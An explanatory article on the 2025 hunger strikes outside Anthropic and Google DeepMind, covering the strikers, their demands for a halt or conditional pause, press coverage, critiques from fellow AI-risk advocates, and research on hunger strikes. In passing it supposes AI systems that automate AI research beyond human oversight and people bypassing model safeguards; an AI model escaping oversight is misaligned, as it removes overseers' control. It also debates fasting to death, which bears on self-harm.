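# The 2025 hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

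## What happened in San Francisco and London

In September 2025 three men went on hunger strike outside the offices of two leading AI companies. Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist from Florida, fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI safety researcher, fasted for seven days outside Google DeepMind's office in London, and Denys Sheremet, a student from Amsterdam, fasted there for 16. They wanted the heads of the companies to help stop a race toward AI that they believed could kill everyone, but neither chief executive answered them.

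Both companies build large AI models, the systems behind chatbots and a growing range of other software. Dario Amodei and other former executives of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, and its models are called Claude. DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis runs it, and its main models are the Gemini series. The two firms compete with each other, with OpenAI and with a few more to release frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Competing is expensive, and Anthropic had just raised about $13 billion when the fast began, according to Wilkins's article on the technology site Futurism, *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*.

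The strikers feared where the contest would lead. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. Definitions vary: OpenAI defines it as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", while Trazzi used a common economic definition, AI that can do any economically valuable task a human can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

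Many researchers and executives shared the strikers' worry about that step. In May 2023 a long list of them, including Amodei and Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. All three strikers knew this, which is why they went to these two companies' offices expecting that somebody inside might agree with them.

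### Who the strikers were

Reichstadter had fasted in public before. In April 2022 he went without food outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County to press for action on climate change. The fast lasted 14 days according to the San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, though he told a reporter three years later that it lasted 15. In June 2022 he climbed the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge in Washington and stayed there for 28 hours to protest the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade. He was a jeweller by trade. According to SFGATE's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*, he had studied mathematics and physics and first came across the risks of AGI around 2000.

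He left two teenage children in Miami to campaign against AI in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to KQED, the local public broadcaster. Sources differ on when he moved. Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, a report for The Epoch Times, writes that he moved in 2022. Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, a profile for the magazine UnHerd, writes that he first arrived in 2024. The later date fits better because, according to Morgan, he came after meeting Sam Kirchner, with whom he helped found the group Stop AI in 2024.

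The two had met through Pause AI, whose code of conduct requires members to obey the law, but they wanted to try civil disobedience. In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, an interview recorded during his fast, Reichstadter explained that the groups also have different aims. Pause AI holds that nobody should build superintelligence until there is a safe way to do it, while Stop AI considers the technology too dangerous ever to build and seeks a permanent ban. Stop AI was tiny, and most of its members had at one time shared a house in West Oakland.

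The group's best-known action before the fasts was on 22 February 2025, when Reichstadter chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of it with other members until the police came and detained several of them. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the blockade can't have kept many people out. Reichstadter, Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at a San Francisco college for more than 40 years, faced trespassing and other charges over this and similar protests. The case was still open when Reichstadter began his fast outside Anthropic. In December 2025 the police arrested him again at OpenAI, for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away.

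The Anthropic fast seems not to have been a Stop AI action, though several reporters treated it as one. Joe Wilkins wrote in Futurism that Reichstadter was protesting as part of the group, and Business Insider introduced him as its founder. Morgan, who went hiking with him some months later, reports that he had left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes but kept up ties with members, including his fellow defendants. Morgan's account is more specific, and it is consistent with the statement Reichstadter released at the start of the fast, which the LessWrong post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* reproduces. In it he speaks for himself and mentions no organisation.

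In November 2025, after the hunger strikes, Stop AI announced that Kirchner had assaulted a fellow member and that it feared he might get a weapon to use against AI company employees. OpenAI locked down its offices, and Stop AI expelled him and restated its commitment to non-violence. Neither KQED nor Morgan connects these events with the hunger strikes.

Trazzi's background was closer to that of the people he was protesting against. He was 29, from Saint-Cloud near Paris, and had studied computer science and AI because he wanted to work on AI safety. In his as-told-to essay *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), which Business Insider ran on the fourth day of his fast, he describes working as a safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks and closed in 2024. He then moved into media, making a podcast on AI safety,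 a documentary on American AI policy and short videos for TikTok and YouTube.

Much less is on record about Sheremet. He flew in from Amsterdam to join Trazzi's strike a few days after it began, and said at the outset that he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted.

A fourth man, Samuel Shadrach, fasted at the same time, but not outside a company's office. Shadrach, a 24-year-old from Bengaluru, India, streamed his hunger strike on YouTube. ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover* identifies him as a 2023 graduate of the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi. "Berkeley" in the headline seems to refer to the ML Safety Scholars Program, a course he completed under the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Shadrach called for a treaty between the United States and China and committed to fasting for at least 18 days. He said he would have been willing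 to fast in front of a laboratory if someone had solved his visa and money problems.

### The order of events

Reichstadter ate his last meal before the strike, chicken and pasta, on 31 August. The next day he took a folding chair and an A-frame chalkboard to Howard Street, wrote "Hunger Strike Day 1" on the board and sat down near Anthropic's entrance. He lived on water, electrolytes and multivitamins, and planned to stay until Amodei responded.

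He also delivered a letter for Amodei, though reports of the date differ by a day. Business Insider and the Standard both say that he handed it over on the first day of the protest, while Zhou gives the date as 2 September. SFGATE counts Tuesday 9 September as the eighth day, which would mean the vigil also began on the 2nd. The most likely explanation is that 1 September was Labor Day, a public holiday, so 2 September was the first working day on which Anthropic's staff would have found him there. A letter delivered on the 2nd would fit Zhou's date and, loosely, the "first day" in the other reports.

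Trazzi began his hunger strike in London on Friday 5 September. The following day, Remmelt (2025) shared Trazzi's opening statement in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. Trazzi wrote that he was there to support Reichstadter, but Reichstadter told Wilkins that nobody had coordinated the London protest with his in advance.

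Trazzi's fast was short. On Thursday 11 September he announced on X that he had fainted and was stopping on the recommendation of two doctors. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported that he continued for longer, but it also got Reichstadter's age wrong. The Standard's account is hard to dispute because its reporter went to Howard Street on the Friday afternoon to meet Reichstadter, who was expecting a call with Trazzi, and learned from him that Trazzi had suspended his strike.

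Sheremet continued his fast, and the next morning he and Reichstadter talked over video with the reporter present. Reichstadter advised Sheremet, the younger of the two, on what to take while fasting. He then told him the story of Abraham bargaining with God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people lived there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who had joined Reichstadter on the pavement, was considering a fast of her own.

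By then Reichstadter was moving less. On 9 September, SFGATE's reporter had found him hunched in the seat of a wheeled walker, drinking water that a construction worker in the building had given him. Around then he said he was "holding up okay". Sheremet stopped on 23 September, and Reichstadter continued until about 1 October. In a closing message, he wrote that people with everything at stake could not stand by, and called the companies' work a "malignant conspiracy" that governments were protecting.

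| Who | Where | Began | Stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter | Anthropic, San Francisco | 1 September (last meal 31 August) | About 1 October | 30 days |
| Michaël Trazzi | Google DeepMind, London | About 5 September | 11 September | 7 days |
| Denys Sheremet | Google DeepMind, London | About 7 September | 23 September | 16 days |
| Samuel Shadrach | Livestream, Bengaluru | Mid-September | Still fasting in late September | At least 13 days |

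### What the companies said

Anthropic did not reply to Business Insider in the first week, and two weeks in, the Standard found that it had still made no public response. Reichstadter's letter asked Amodei to stop developing the technology or else to meet him and explain why he had the right to put other people in danger. Amodei may not have read it. Business Insider wrote that Reichstadter had delivered the letter to Amodei's desk, but according to the Standard's more detailed account, he gave it to a security guard in the lobby. He received no answer and no meeting. Anthropic seems to have stayed silent long after the fast ended, as Morgan, writing in late February 2026, reported no response from the company. Nine months after that, a different protester, Elliot Callender, was fasting outside the same headquarters, as Davis (2026) reported for Gizmodo in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving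 AI Is Happening*.

Morgan isn't quite right that DeepMind did not respond either. Its director of communications gave Hayden Field a general statement for an article in The Verge, saying that people hold different views on AI and that safety is a priority for the company. The statement did not address Trazzi and Sheremet's only request, a public commitment from Hassabis. Hassabis also did not answer a letter sent to him. Some employees of both companies stopped to talk to the strikers, but they spoke only for themselves.

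### How the press covered it

The first report was Wilkins's *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*, published in Futurism while Reichstadter was still alone. Wider coverage began after the protest in London did. Business Insider published a news story around 8 September, three days after Trazzi began his strike there, and later ran an essay by him. SFGATE, the Standard and The Epoch Times each sent someone to Howard Street between 9 and 13 September. Field's article in The Verge followed around the middle of the month, and The Telegraph sent Matthew Field to the London protest. ThePrint covered Shadrach near the end of September. *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026), the post that introduced Trazzi's 22-minute documentary about the protest, also lists Sky News. This was a lot of coverage for four people without an organisation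 behind them, and a good part of it appeared in outlets that follow the technology industry closely.

Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) opens with the growing "desperation" of people trying to stop AI. The Telegraph's headline called the strikers "Anti-AI Doom Prophets". ThePrint compared Shadrach's fears to an episode of *Black Mirror* and quoted an X user who told him to hold his breath and stomp his feet. None of this was especially hostile for protest coverage, but someone who read only the headlines would have thought the strikers were eccentrics.

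Readers who read past the opening of the coverage learned more about the strikers' arguments. *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (Murrell, 2025), a post on a technology blog, reproduces a passage from the Telegraph article that states the strikers' main grievance about as well as they did: the heads of DeepMind and OpenAI signed a warning about extinction while putting hundreds of billions into new models. Zhou gave Reichstadter room to explain his reasoning, including that he expected somebody to get round the safeguards on a model able to design biological weapons, and that he hoped for an agreement between the superpowers. Business Insider went furthest by publishing an as-told-to essay, which presents the subject's own case without the interviewer's questions.

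Wilkins was a more awkward ally. He clearly sympathized with Reichstadter for taking on Anthropic but was not convinced by his warnings of extinction. In his first article, he wrote that AGI was probably decades away, if it came at all, and that some scholars thought talk of a race helped the companies by keeping investors keen and regulators scared. He then turned to Kim Crawley, a cybersecurity researcher whose campaign, StopGenAI, is about people losing their livelihoods to AI.

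The coverage was least accurate about the men's demands. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals did, whereas Trazzi and Sheremet wanted DeepMind to say that it would stop if the other major companies did. Business Insider's summary said both Reichstadter and Trazzi were demanding that AI companies halt development, and the story didn't include Trazzi's explanation of his condition until near the end. The Standard wrongly attributed Trazzi's condition to Reichstadter as well.

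## What the strikers demanded and why they fasted

### Two different demands

The three men used nearly the same words for most of what they said. Trazzi and Sheremet adopted the framing of Reichstadter's opening statement, including its claim that "we are in an emergency", and like him they called on managers, directors and employees to do everything in their power to stop the race. They disagreed with him about what the company should do first.

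Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop developing frontier models whatever its rivals did. The San Francisco Standard lists three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain why he believes he has the right to risk other people's lives. The explanation was only a fallback, as it had been in his letter, though the list doesn't show this. He told Wilkins, "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation." One conversation would therefore have been enough to end the fast, though presumably not the protest.

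He told Business Insider that the race to build general, superhuman AI had to stop, but that "great things could be done with very limited systems". In his opening statement, he also asked Anthropic's staff to repair the harm AI had already done and to make sure the public knew of the danger.

Trazzi and Sheremet wanted Hassabis to commit to a conditional pause. In the statement that Remmelt reproduces, Trazzi asks him to say publicly that DeepMind will stop developing frontier models, provided that every other major AI company agrees to stop too.

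The modest demand fits what Trazzi feared. He says in *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* that he doesn't believe current models can directly cause a catastrophe. He feared a system that could automate AI research and build ever stronger successors without human oversight, and he thought such a system would more likely than not exist before 2030. If the danger comes from models that nobody has built yet, a company can do as he asked and keep selling its current ones.

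In his written statement he spoke of halting *development*, but in both Business Insider pieces he spoke of not *releasing* new models. A company could stop releasing models and keep training stronger ones for its own use, and those are the models that might automate research. The written version is the better guide to what he wanted, and he returned to it in 2026.

### Reichstadter's moral argument

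Reichstadter gave different parts of his case against Anthropic to different reporters over about two weeks. He told Wilkins that the systems the companies are trying to build, which would exceed human abilities "in every important respect", are a new class of danger, and that no company has a practical plan for controlling one.

He added that the people building the technology know this. He told the Standard that Anthropic was building technology that its chief executive, Amodei, "acknowledges puts my life at risk". He had good grounds for saying so. Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction and said in an interview that year that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong, on the scale of human civilisation, might be between 10 and 25 percent.

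Nobody outside the companies had agreed to run that risk. Someone who boards an experimental aircraft chooses to take the risk, but Reichstadter's children in Miami had made no such choice. He said that "none of these companies have a right to do what they're doing" and that they were "consciously endangering" him and his family. The word "consciously" matters because a company that sincerely thought its product harmless would be making a mistake, while one that puts the danger at 10 percent and carries on is knowingly risking other people's lives. The demand for a meeting follows from this. Anyone who puts others in danger and won't stop at least owes them an explanation, which Reichstadter wanted to hear "to my face".

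Drivers also impose risks on strangers without asking, but those risks are tiny and the law limits them, so the comparison doesn't help a company much if it accepts Amodei's figure. A stronger objection to the argument is that Amodei was estimating the danger from AI as a whole, not the part that Anthropic adds. If other companies would build superintelligence anyway, most of that danger would exist without Anthropic, and Anthropic might even be reducing it.

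Anthropic's leaders reply, more or less, that AGI is coming whoever builds it, so it is better for careful companies to be in front. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei compared AI development to a bus that nobody could stop but people could steer. He told a podcast interviewer that a pause was not possible, because geopolitical adversaries would carry on and trillions of dollars of capital worked against even slight restraint.

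Reichstadter rejected this. When he described the race to Zhou, he talked about the hundreds of billions of dollars and the thousands of engineers "in companies like this one", and people decide where money and engineers go. A careful company's lead also does little good if nobody knows how to control the result. In an account of its views on safety, Anthropic itself described a pessimistic scenario in which people cannot control a system more capable than themselves, and so must not build one.

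His second demand addressed the problem of rivals. If competition makes it pointless for one company to stop, he argued, that company should use its money and influence to get the superpowers to prohibit the technology. He told Zhou that he didn't know how long such an agreement would take. He also thought the decisive breakthrough might already be "sitting in the minds of one of these engineers", which left little time to steer the technology.

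The disagreement is about whether Anthropic adds more danger by speeding up the race than its safety work removes, which nobody could measure in 2025. Reichstadter's argument is strongest against people who accept Amodei's odds and haven't seriously asked that question. It is weaker against someone who has asked it and believes that Anthropic's departure would leave the same race in worse hands. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, later wrote that a single company's pause "would accomplish little", and quoted Anthropic's view that it would only change who was in front. This objection doesn't apply to Trazzi and Sheremet's demand.

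### How a conditional pause works

Suppose DeepMind and Anthropic are the only two companies at the frontier. Each can say nothing or promise to halt if the other agrees to halt. Making the promise counts as agreeing.

| DeepMind | Anthropic | Who has to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Says nothing | Nobody |
| Promises | Says nothing | Nobody, because Anthropic has not agreed |
| Says nothing | Promises | Nobody, because DeepMind has not agreed |
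| Promises | Promises | Both companies |

Company leaders say they fear pausing while a competitor pulls ahead, but that can't happen as long as both companies keep their word.

Suppose Hassabis would rather see both companies halt than see both race, which is close to what he said at Davos in January 2026. If Anthropic doesn't promise to halt, the race continues whether or not DeepMind promises. If Anthropic does promise, a promise from DeepMind leads both companies to halt, which he prefers. So promising can't leave him worse off and may leave him better off. Keeping quiet wouldn't get Anthropic to halt alone, because its promise is conditional too. A chief executive who still refuses must either prefer the race or doubt that the others would keep their word.

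That doubt is reasonable, because a company that promised to stop and then kept training in secret would gain the lead that the condition is meant to prevent. The promise is therefore only as reliable as the checks on it, and Trazzi and Sheremet's one-sentence demand didn't include any. Stop The AI Race (2026), which announced a march by the campaign that Trazzi organised the following year, added independent auditors for this purpose.

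In September 2025, the condition for a halt was that the other companies agree to halt, whereas in the 2026 version it was that every other lab in the world "credibly does the same". Read strictly, the 2026 condition lets two companies keep racing indefinitely without breaking their word, because each can wait for the other to stop first, so they would have to agree on a date to stop.

Adding companies makes the promise even easier to make and less likely to take effect, because with ten companies, one refusal releases the other nine. The 2026 announcement says that the original request to Hassabis covered every lab in the world, "including in China and the US". The 2025 statements refer only to "all the other major AI companies", so it is unclear whether a Chinese firm's refusal could keep the promise from taking effect.

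Trazzi saw a promise of this kind as a step toward a pause. If enough company heads made it in public, he told Business Insider, there would be "global coordination around a pause". Each company head who makes the promise leaves the next with less of an excuse, and once they have all made it, governments that want a binding rule can expect less resistance from the industry. Governments would eventually have to be involved, because companies have no power to inspect or punish one another across borders. In *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, a local television report by Campbell (2026), Trazzi says that first everyone agrees to the conditional pause, and then "I think we can enforce" it. He wanted a commitment for the same reason. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, a series of forum posts, Trazzi (2026) objects that a chief executive who "expects" to pause has not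 committed to anything.

Several writers not involved in the fasts later took up this reasoning. The novelist Robin Sloan joined one of Trazzi's marches because it had an actual objective that somebody could conceivably meet, which Sloan found rare in a protest (*Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, 2026). Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complained in *Open Thread 427* that most real-world debate about pausing had never got past the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral.

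Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why a pause would be hard to coordinate. Four of the people supposedly trapped in the race, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, say that AI puts humanity at risk, and they are about as rich and well connected as anyone alive. If they decided together that they wanted to pause, Grace asks, couldn't they work out how to verify it and get China's leader on the phone? This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats the race as inevitable. But she mostly asks questions, and investors and the Chinese government would each need their own reasons to go along.

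### Why they fasted, and why outside Anthropic

The strikers said they fasted because people who believe there is an emergency ought to act as if there is one. Reichstadter ended his opening statement with that appeal. Sheremet asked how the public could be expected to react properly when those who saw the danger wouldn't even call it an emergency, and Trazzi described the fast as "aligning actions with beliefs". There is sense in this, because going hungry for weeks is hard to fake, and somebody who says that AI may kill everyone but spends the week as usual gives listeners a reason to think he doesn't mean it.

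Reichstadter also thought that arguing had already achieved most of what it could. In *Day 16 Hunger Strike* he says that he had talked to hundreds or thousands of people on the street, and that many immediately told him AI would end up killing everybody, but he found few willing to do something about it. When the conversation turned to why Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known writer on extinction from AI, wasn't on hunger strike, Reichstadter replied that people "can find many different reasons not to do things". He didn't think he needed a majority, and later told Morgan that he was looking for "a viable coalition of individuals who are willing to push back".

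Reichstadter modeled his protest on the civil rights movement. He said in the same interview that police arrested 5,000 schoolchildren during the Birmingham campaign of 1963, and that the sight of it changed how the whole country saw segregation and led directly to the introduction of the Civil Rights Act. The parallel is loose, because police in Birmingham attacked thousands of marchers in front of cameras, whereas the company left Reichstadter alone as he sat outside in a folding chair.

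Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic even though it had a reputation for taking safety more seriously than its competitors. The fullest defence of that choice is a LessWrong comment by Trazzi, whose reasons may not be Reichstadter's. Trazzi said that Stop AI had already chained the doors at OpenAI, and that he expected OpenAI would have removed a hunger striker sooner. He conceded that, at first glance, it would make more sense to protest outside the most reckless company.

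Trazzi put more weight on Anthropic's staff. Many of them cared about safety, so he thought a hunger strike at the entrance would start arguments inside the building that it wouldn't start elsewhere, especially if security threw the striker out. His precedent was the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill to set safety rules for the largest models. He believed the main pressures on Anthropic then had come from Amazon, one of its big investors, and from its own safety-minded employees. Reichstadter seems to have had a similar hope, since he addressed his statement to employees as well as managers and talked of finding ten people of integrity among them.

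Amodei's record also made Anthropic an attractive target. Amodei had said more than once that he had done more than any other company head to speak publicly about the risks, so Trazzi thought he would look inconsistent if he treated the strike badly. That gave reporters a story, and Trazzi thought Reichstadter had a much better chance of getting a meeting at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Trazzi used the same reasoning in London. He argued that Hassabis could reasonably make the statement he was requesting, given what Hassabis had already said about safety, and that DeepMind might well give in. A few days into his own fast, Trazzi reported three interviews with journalists in 24 hours and encouragement from passers-by, including Google and DeepMind employees.

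The last part of the plan was for others to imitate the strike. Trazzi predicted that a strike outside one company would probably lead to strikes outside the others. If that happened, several chief executives would face the same question at once, which is what a conditional pause requires. He wrote this at about the time he began his own fast, which could itself help make the prediction come true. Sheremet joined him within days.

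Shadrach's fast in India is less clear evidence of imitation. In *Samuel Shadrach Interviewed*, recorded on the eighth day of his fast, he talks mainly about his frustration with the AI safety field. He had come back to LessWrong after two years away and found the same people making "the same boring speeches" while AI had become far more capable. He put the chance of superintelligence by 2035 at 40 to 50 percent or more, and felt that if he did nothing, the fate of the species might be at stake.

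## Objections from people who shared the strikers' fears

Some of the sharpest criticism of the fasts came from people who agreed that AI might kill everyone. They argued about the fasts in September 2025 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site for people trying to work out how to do the most good.

The longest argument followed a LessWrong post by Mikhail Samin. He had talked to Reichstadter before the Anthropic fast and come away unconvinced that Reichstadter had a theory of change, an account of how going hungry would lead to the result he wanted. Samin did not object to protest or sacrifice in general. He thought large movements could use protest very effectively, and said he had once risked prison.

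Samin wrote that he felt "great empathy and deep respect" for the strikers but wished they hadn't started. In his view, a hunger strike needs a just demand, a wise strategy, a group of supporters, and a target that will either give in or look like a villain for refusing. He thought no AI company would change course for a few outsiders, so he called the fasts "vibe-protesting", meaning that the men had chosen what felt right without working out whether it would help.

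Trazzi replied during his own fast that most of this applied to Reichstadter and not to the London strike, and Samin agreed. Trazzi also said he had thought hard about whether the fast would do good, and invited Samin to discuss it outside DeepMind's office. But he didn't disown Reichstadter, and said he wouldn't have been there without him.

### Was the threat empty?

Before Trazzi began his fast, one commenter told him in person that if he wasn't willing to die, DeepMind could ignore him because the fast would end by itself. If he did die, the commenter argued, the world would lose someone who could have contributed more alive, and DeepMind should still ignore him, presumably because a company that gives in to one such threat invites others. Sheremet announced a time limit, which made it even easier to wait him out.

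The same commenter doubted that this mattered much, since nobody expected Trazzi to starve himself to death. Trazzi had mainly hoped that others would follow him, and Sheremet already had. Shadrach promised not to fast to death in his post *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI*, and a reader asked, "at acknowledged risk of sounding like an evil robot", why anyone in charge would then change course. Another reader replied that people who see a man suffering on purpose wonder why, and may look at his arguments. Shadrach said he wanted to reach the public as well as the laboratories.

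Fasting without meaning to die has a respectable precedent. Most hunger strikes don't end in death, and Gandhi undertook several fasts of fixed length. The Irish Times writes that he always announced a limit in advance, but he declared his 1932 fast over separate electorates a fast unto death. Gandhi was already famous, though, and three little-known men could not count on the same attention.

The dilemma therefore counts against the London fast as a way to force DeepMind to act, which was not Trazzi's main aim. It applies less well to Reichstadter, who had set no end date. Samin couldn't tell what he would do if Anthropic never answered. In *AI #133*, an issue of his newsletter on AI, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that an open-ended strike puts pressure on its target because the toll rises slowly, something may go badly wrong, and part of the signal is how far the striker goes before he gives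 up. That pressure depends on real danger, which Samin objected to.

Samin also wrote that the movement didn't need martyrs. The best-known counterexample is the 1981 strike in which Bobby Sands and nine other Irish republican prisoners died. Waging Nonviolence's *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (2013) recounts that although the British government made no concessions, recruitment to the IRA then rose and foreign media grew more sympathetic. But Sands had a large movement behind him, and voters elected him to Parliament while he was fasting. A death outside Anthropic would have had no such movement to strengthen, and most people worried about AI would not want to bring recruits to an armed group.

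### Attention for what?

Samin thought a hunger strike was poor publicity because it doesn't explain that scientists think AI might kill everyone, or why. He thought the public needed to hear this, not that someone was terrified of AI. He added that people also pay attention to "luddites, lunatics, and crackpots", and that such an extreme tactic was more likely to marginalize the strikers' views than to make them respectable.

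His opponents replied that the danger first had to enter the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers worth serious discussion. One of them proposed a rougher standard for judging publicity, which asks whether the protest gets attention, whether the attention is mostly positive, and whether anybody is lying or breaking the law. By that standard the fasts did reasonably well. The articles were more favorable than their headlines, and they reported the scientists' warnings, which the strikers couldn't explain just by fasting.

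A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Reichstadter's fast would interest almost nobody who wasn't already sympathetic, and suspected that its hidden purpose was to show loyalty to other radicals. The press coverage showed that the critic was wrong about how much interest the fast would attract.

Trazzi also pointed to conversations with DeepMind employees, including David Silver, one of its leading researchers. One commenter had expected less and thought better of the protest as a result. Samin was unimpressed because, he said, some people at DeepMind already thought catastrophe was more likely than Yudkowsky did and still worked there. He allowed that the fast might lead them to raise the subject with colleagues. Sympathy from such people is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind, but they could still start the arguments Trazzi hoped for inside DeepMind by talking to colleagues.

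### Casting the target as a villain

Samin also objected that a hunger strike presents its target as someone who would let a person suffer or die, whereas other protests let people criticize a decision without implying this. Trazzi answered that he had never framed Hassabis as a villain and asked for evidence that he had. Samin replied that a hunger strike is the wrong tool for anyone who doesn't want to portray its target that way.

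Activists' own advice supports Samin here. Beautiful Trouble's *Hunger strike*, an entry in a handbook of protest tactics, explains that the striker forces the target to give in or be seen as a "heartless villain". Trazzi's intentions don't change that, and his modest demand may even have increased the pressure, because refusing a small request from a hungry man looks worse than refusing a demand to close a laboratory.

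Other commenters doubted that this was a fault. One asked whether any protest avoids implying that its target has done wrong, particularly when the wrong is causing human extinction. Another was willing to call some AI chief executives evil for chasing status and profit without seriously checking whether their products might kill everyone, but thought Hassabis and Amodei were among those who deserved it least. Samin said he had no objection in principle to calling people evil, but didn't see how a hunger strike would persuade the public that they were. Someone replied that a chief executive who says nothing while people starve outside at least looks unfeeling.

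### Asking companies or asking governments

Samin thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that every major AI company would agree to stop unless the US government made them. Without that agreement, Hassabis's conditional promise would never take effect, and if a government did force everyone to stop, DeepMind would have to stop whether or not it had promised. Samin suggested asking the companies to tell the government to "stop everyone, including us".

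A commenter who was otherwise sceptical of the strikes called the conditional demand "a very smart move" for the same reason that Samin thought it useless. DeepMind could agree while giving up almost nothing, because its rivals wouldn't agree, and campaigners for a pause would still get a lot of publicity. Mowshowitz liked the request too, and quoted someone called Simeon, who said the statement would have "massive" symbolic power even if the condition was never met.

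Another commenter valued the demand because a company that opposes a pause would have to explain why when answering Trazzi's question. It may think that pausing is harmful whoever does it, or only that pausing alone would be harmful.

Samin is right that the promise wouldn't stop anything by itself. But his alternative is also a public statement, and a company could tell Washington that it favours a ban while counting on the ban not to pass. The strikers could have asked for both, and Reichstadter's demand for an international halt already came close to Samin's alternative.

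### The danger to the strikers and to imitators

Some of the men's defenders said that they weren't seriously risking their lives, since they were young, drinking water and near hospitals. Samin replied that a hunger strike kills eventually, whatever supplements the striker takes. *Characteristics of Inmates Who Initiate Hunger Strikes* (Reeves, Tamburello and colleagues, 2017), a study in a psychiatric journal, calls hunger strikes "potentially lethal". Sands died on his 66th day. According to The Nation's *Starving for Justice*, the body usually begins to break down after about 40 days, with failing sight, internal bleeding, nerve damage and weakening of the heart muscle. Strikers can be in danger before then, as Trazzi was when he fainted within a week.

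People who otherwise agreed were divided over whether anyone should take such a risk. Ben Pace wrote that he would die to reduce the risk of extinction by even a fairly small percentage, and that risking your own life is morally different from risking other people's, much as medical ethics treats self-experimentation as a special case. Samin said he would also die for a small chance of preventing disaster, but that most people who think they face that choice are wrong. He wanted the community to assume that anyone planning to sacrifice their life had miscalculated, especially if people who shared their values thought so too.

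Another commenter wanted a flat rule against hunger strikes, because so many people have martyred themselves uselessly. This person worried that readers who were already suicidal and needed help might persuade themselves that dying would help to save the world. That seems the most serious of the objections, because even if all three strikers went home healthy, they could still have set an example for someone more fragile.

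Trazzi had hoped others would imitate him, which made the problem harder to avoid. One critic argued that the protest still wouldn't work if the people who joined him were also unwilling to die, and that if they were willing, he would have drawn them into more danger than he accepted himself. Shadrach wrote that he might consider fasting to death if he thought superintelligence was more likely than not to arrive within a year. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum reported the post about Reichstadter to the moderators, arguing that attention would encourage others to harm themselves.

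One reader said the community should show solidarity instead of picking the protest apart. Samin replied, "If I ever do something stupid, please tell me," and argued that a group that won't criticise sacrifices will end up with many needless ones.

### What research says about hunger strikes

Most of these arguments depend on whether hunger strikes work, but few of the people making them cited any research on it. The broadest study, *Starving for change* (Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, 2008), used reports of strikes between 1906 and 2004 from the New York Times, The Economist and Keesing's, a digest of world news. It found that hunger strikes were typically small, brief and "relatively successful tactics against the state". The sample held more than a thousand strikes, according to Inquest, a magazine about imprisonment, which calls the tactic "extremely effective".

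That is less encouraging for the strikers than it sounds, because the New York Times doesn't report most hunger strikes. A thousand or so over 99 years is around ten a year for the whole world. Reeves and colleagues went through the medical records of a single American state's prisons and found 292 hunger strikes between January 2005 and September 2015, or about 27 a year. Of those, 71 percent lasted three days or less. Foreign correspondents don't write about a prisoner who gives up after a few days, so a sample taken from newspapers leaves out most of the failures. It also leaves out small successes, such as a prisoner who gets a new cell, but the short strikes probably include more people who just stopped.

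*Achieving justice by starvation* (Hagesæter, 2014), a master's thesis at the University of Bergen, also relied on strikes reported in the media. It sorted them by whether they ended in concession, surrender, death or force, and estimated how a strike's circumstances changed the odds of each ending. Coalition governments were more willing to concede, and strikers had slightly better chances outside democracies. States also learned from earlier strikes how to avoid deaths. None of these findings applies easily to a company with a single chief executive.

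The larger difficulty is that most modern hunger strikers have been prisoners. The state holds them in custody and can usually end a strike by granting something specific. The Nation reports that a 2012 fast by 1,500 Palestinian prisoners won family visits for 400 of them and got 19 out of solitary confinement. Anthropic did not hold Reichstadter in custody, and the only small favour it could grant him was a meeting. Stephen Scanlan, the study's lead author, told The Nation that targets usually make concessions once a striker may become a martyr, and the London strikers never came near that point.

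Scanlan and colleagues also describe a successful strike as a kind of "political jiu-jitsu", nonviolence theorist Gene Sharp's term for turning an opponent's strength against it. When the authorities force-fed suffragettes, for instance, their harshness won sympathy for the women. The AI companies did not treat the strikers harshly, so the strikers could not win sympathy in this way.

Large hunger strikes can fail too. Some 30,000 prisoners in California joined a strike against solitary confinement in 2013, and the governor refused to negotiate. They stopped after two state legislators promised a hearing. The Nation says the strike failed because there was no wider movement able to frighten the government, but credits the prisoners with making solitary confinement a more prominent issue. Drawing attention to the cause without winning the demand is probably the closest parallel to what Trazzi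 could hope for, although he had far fewer people.

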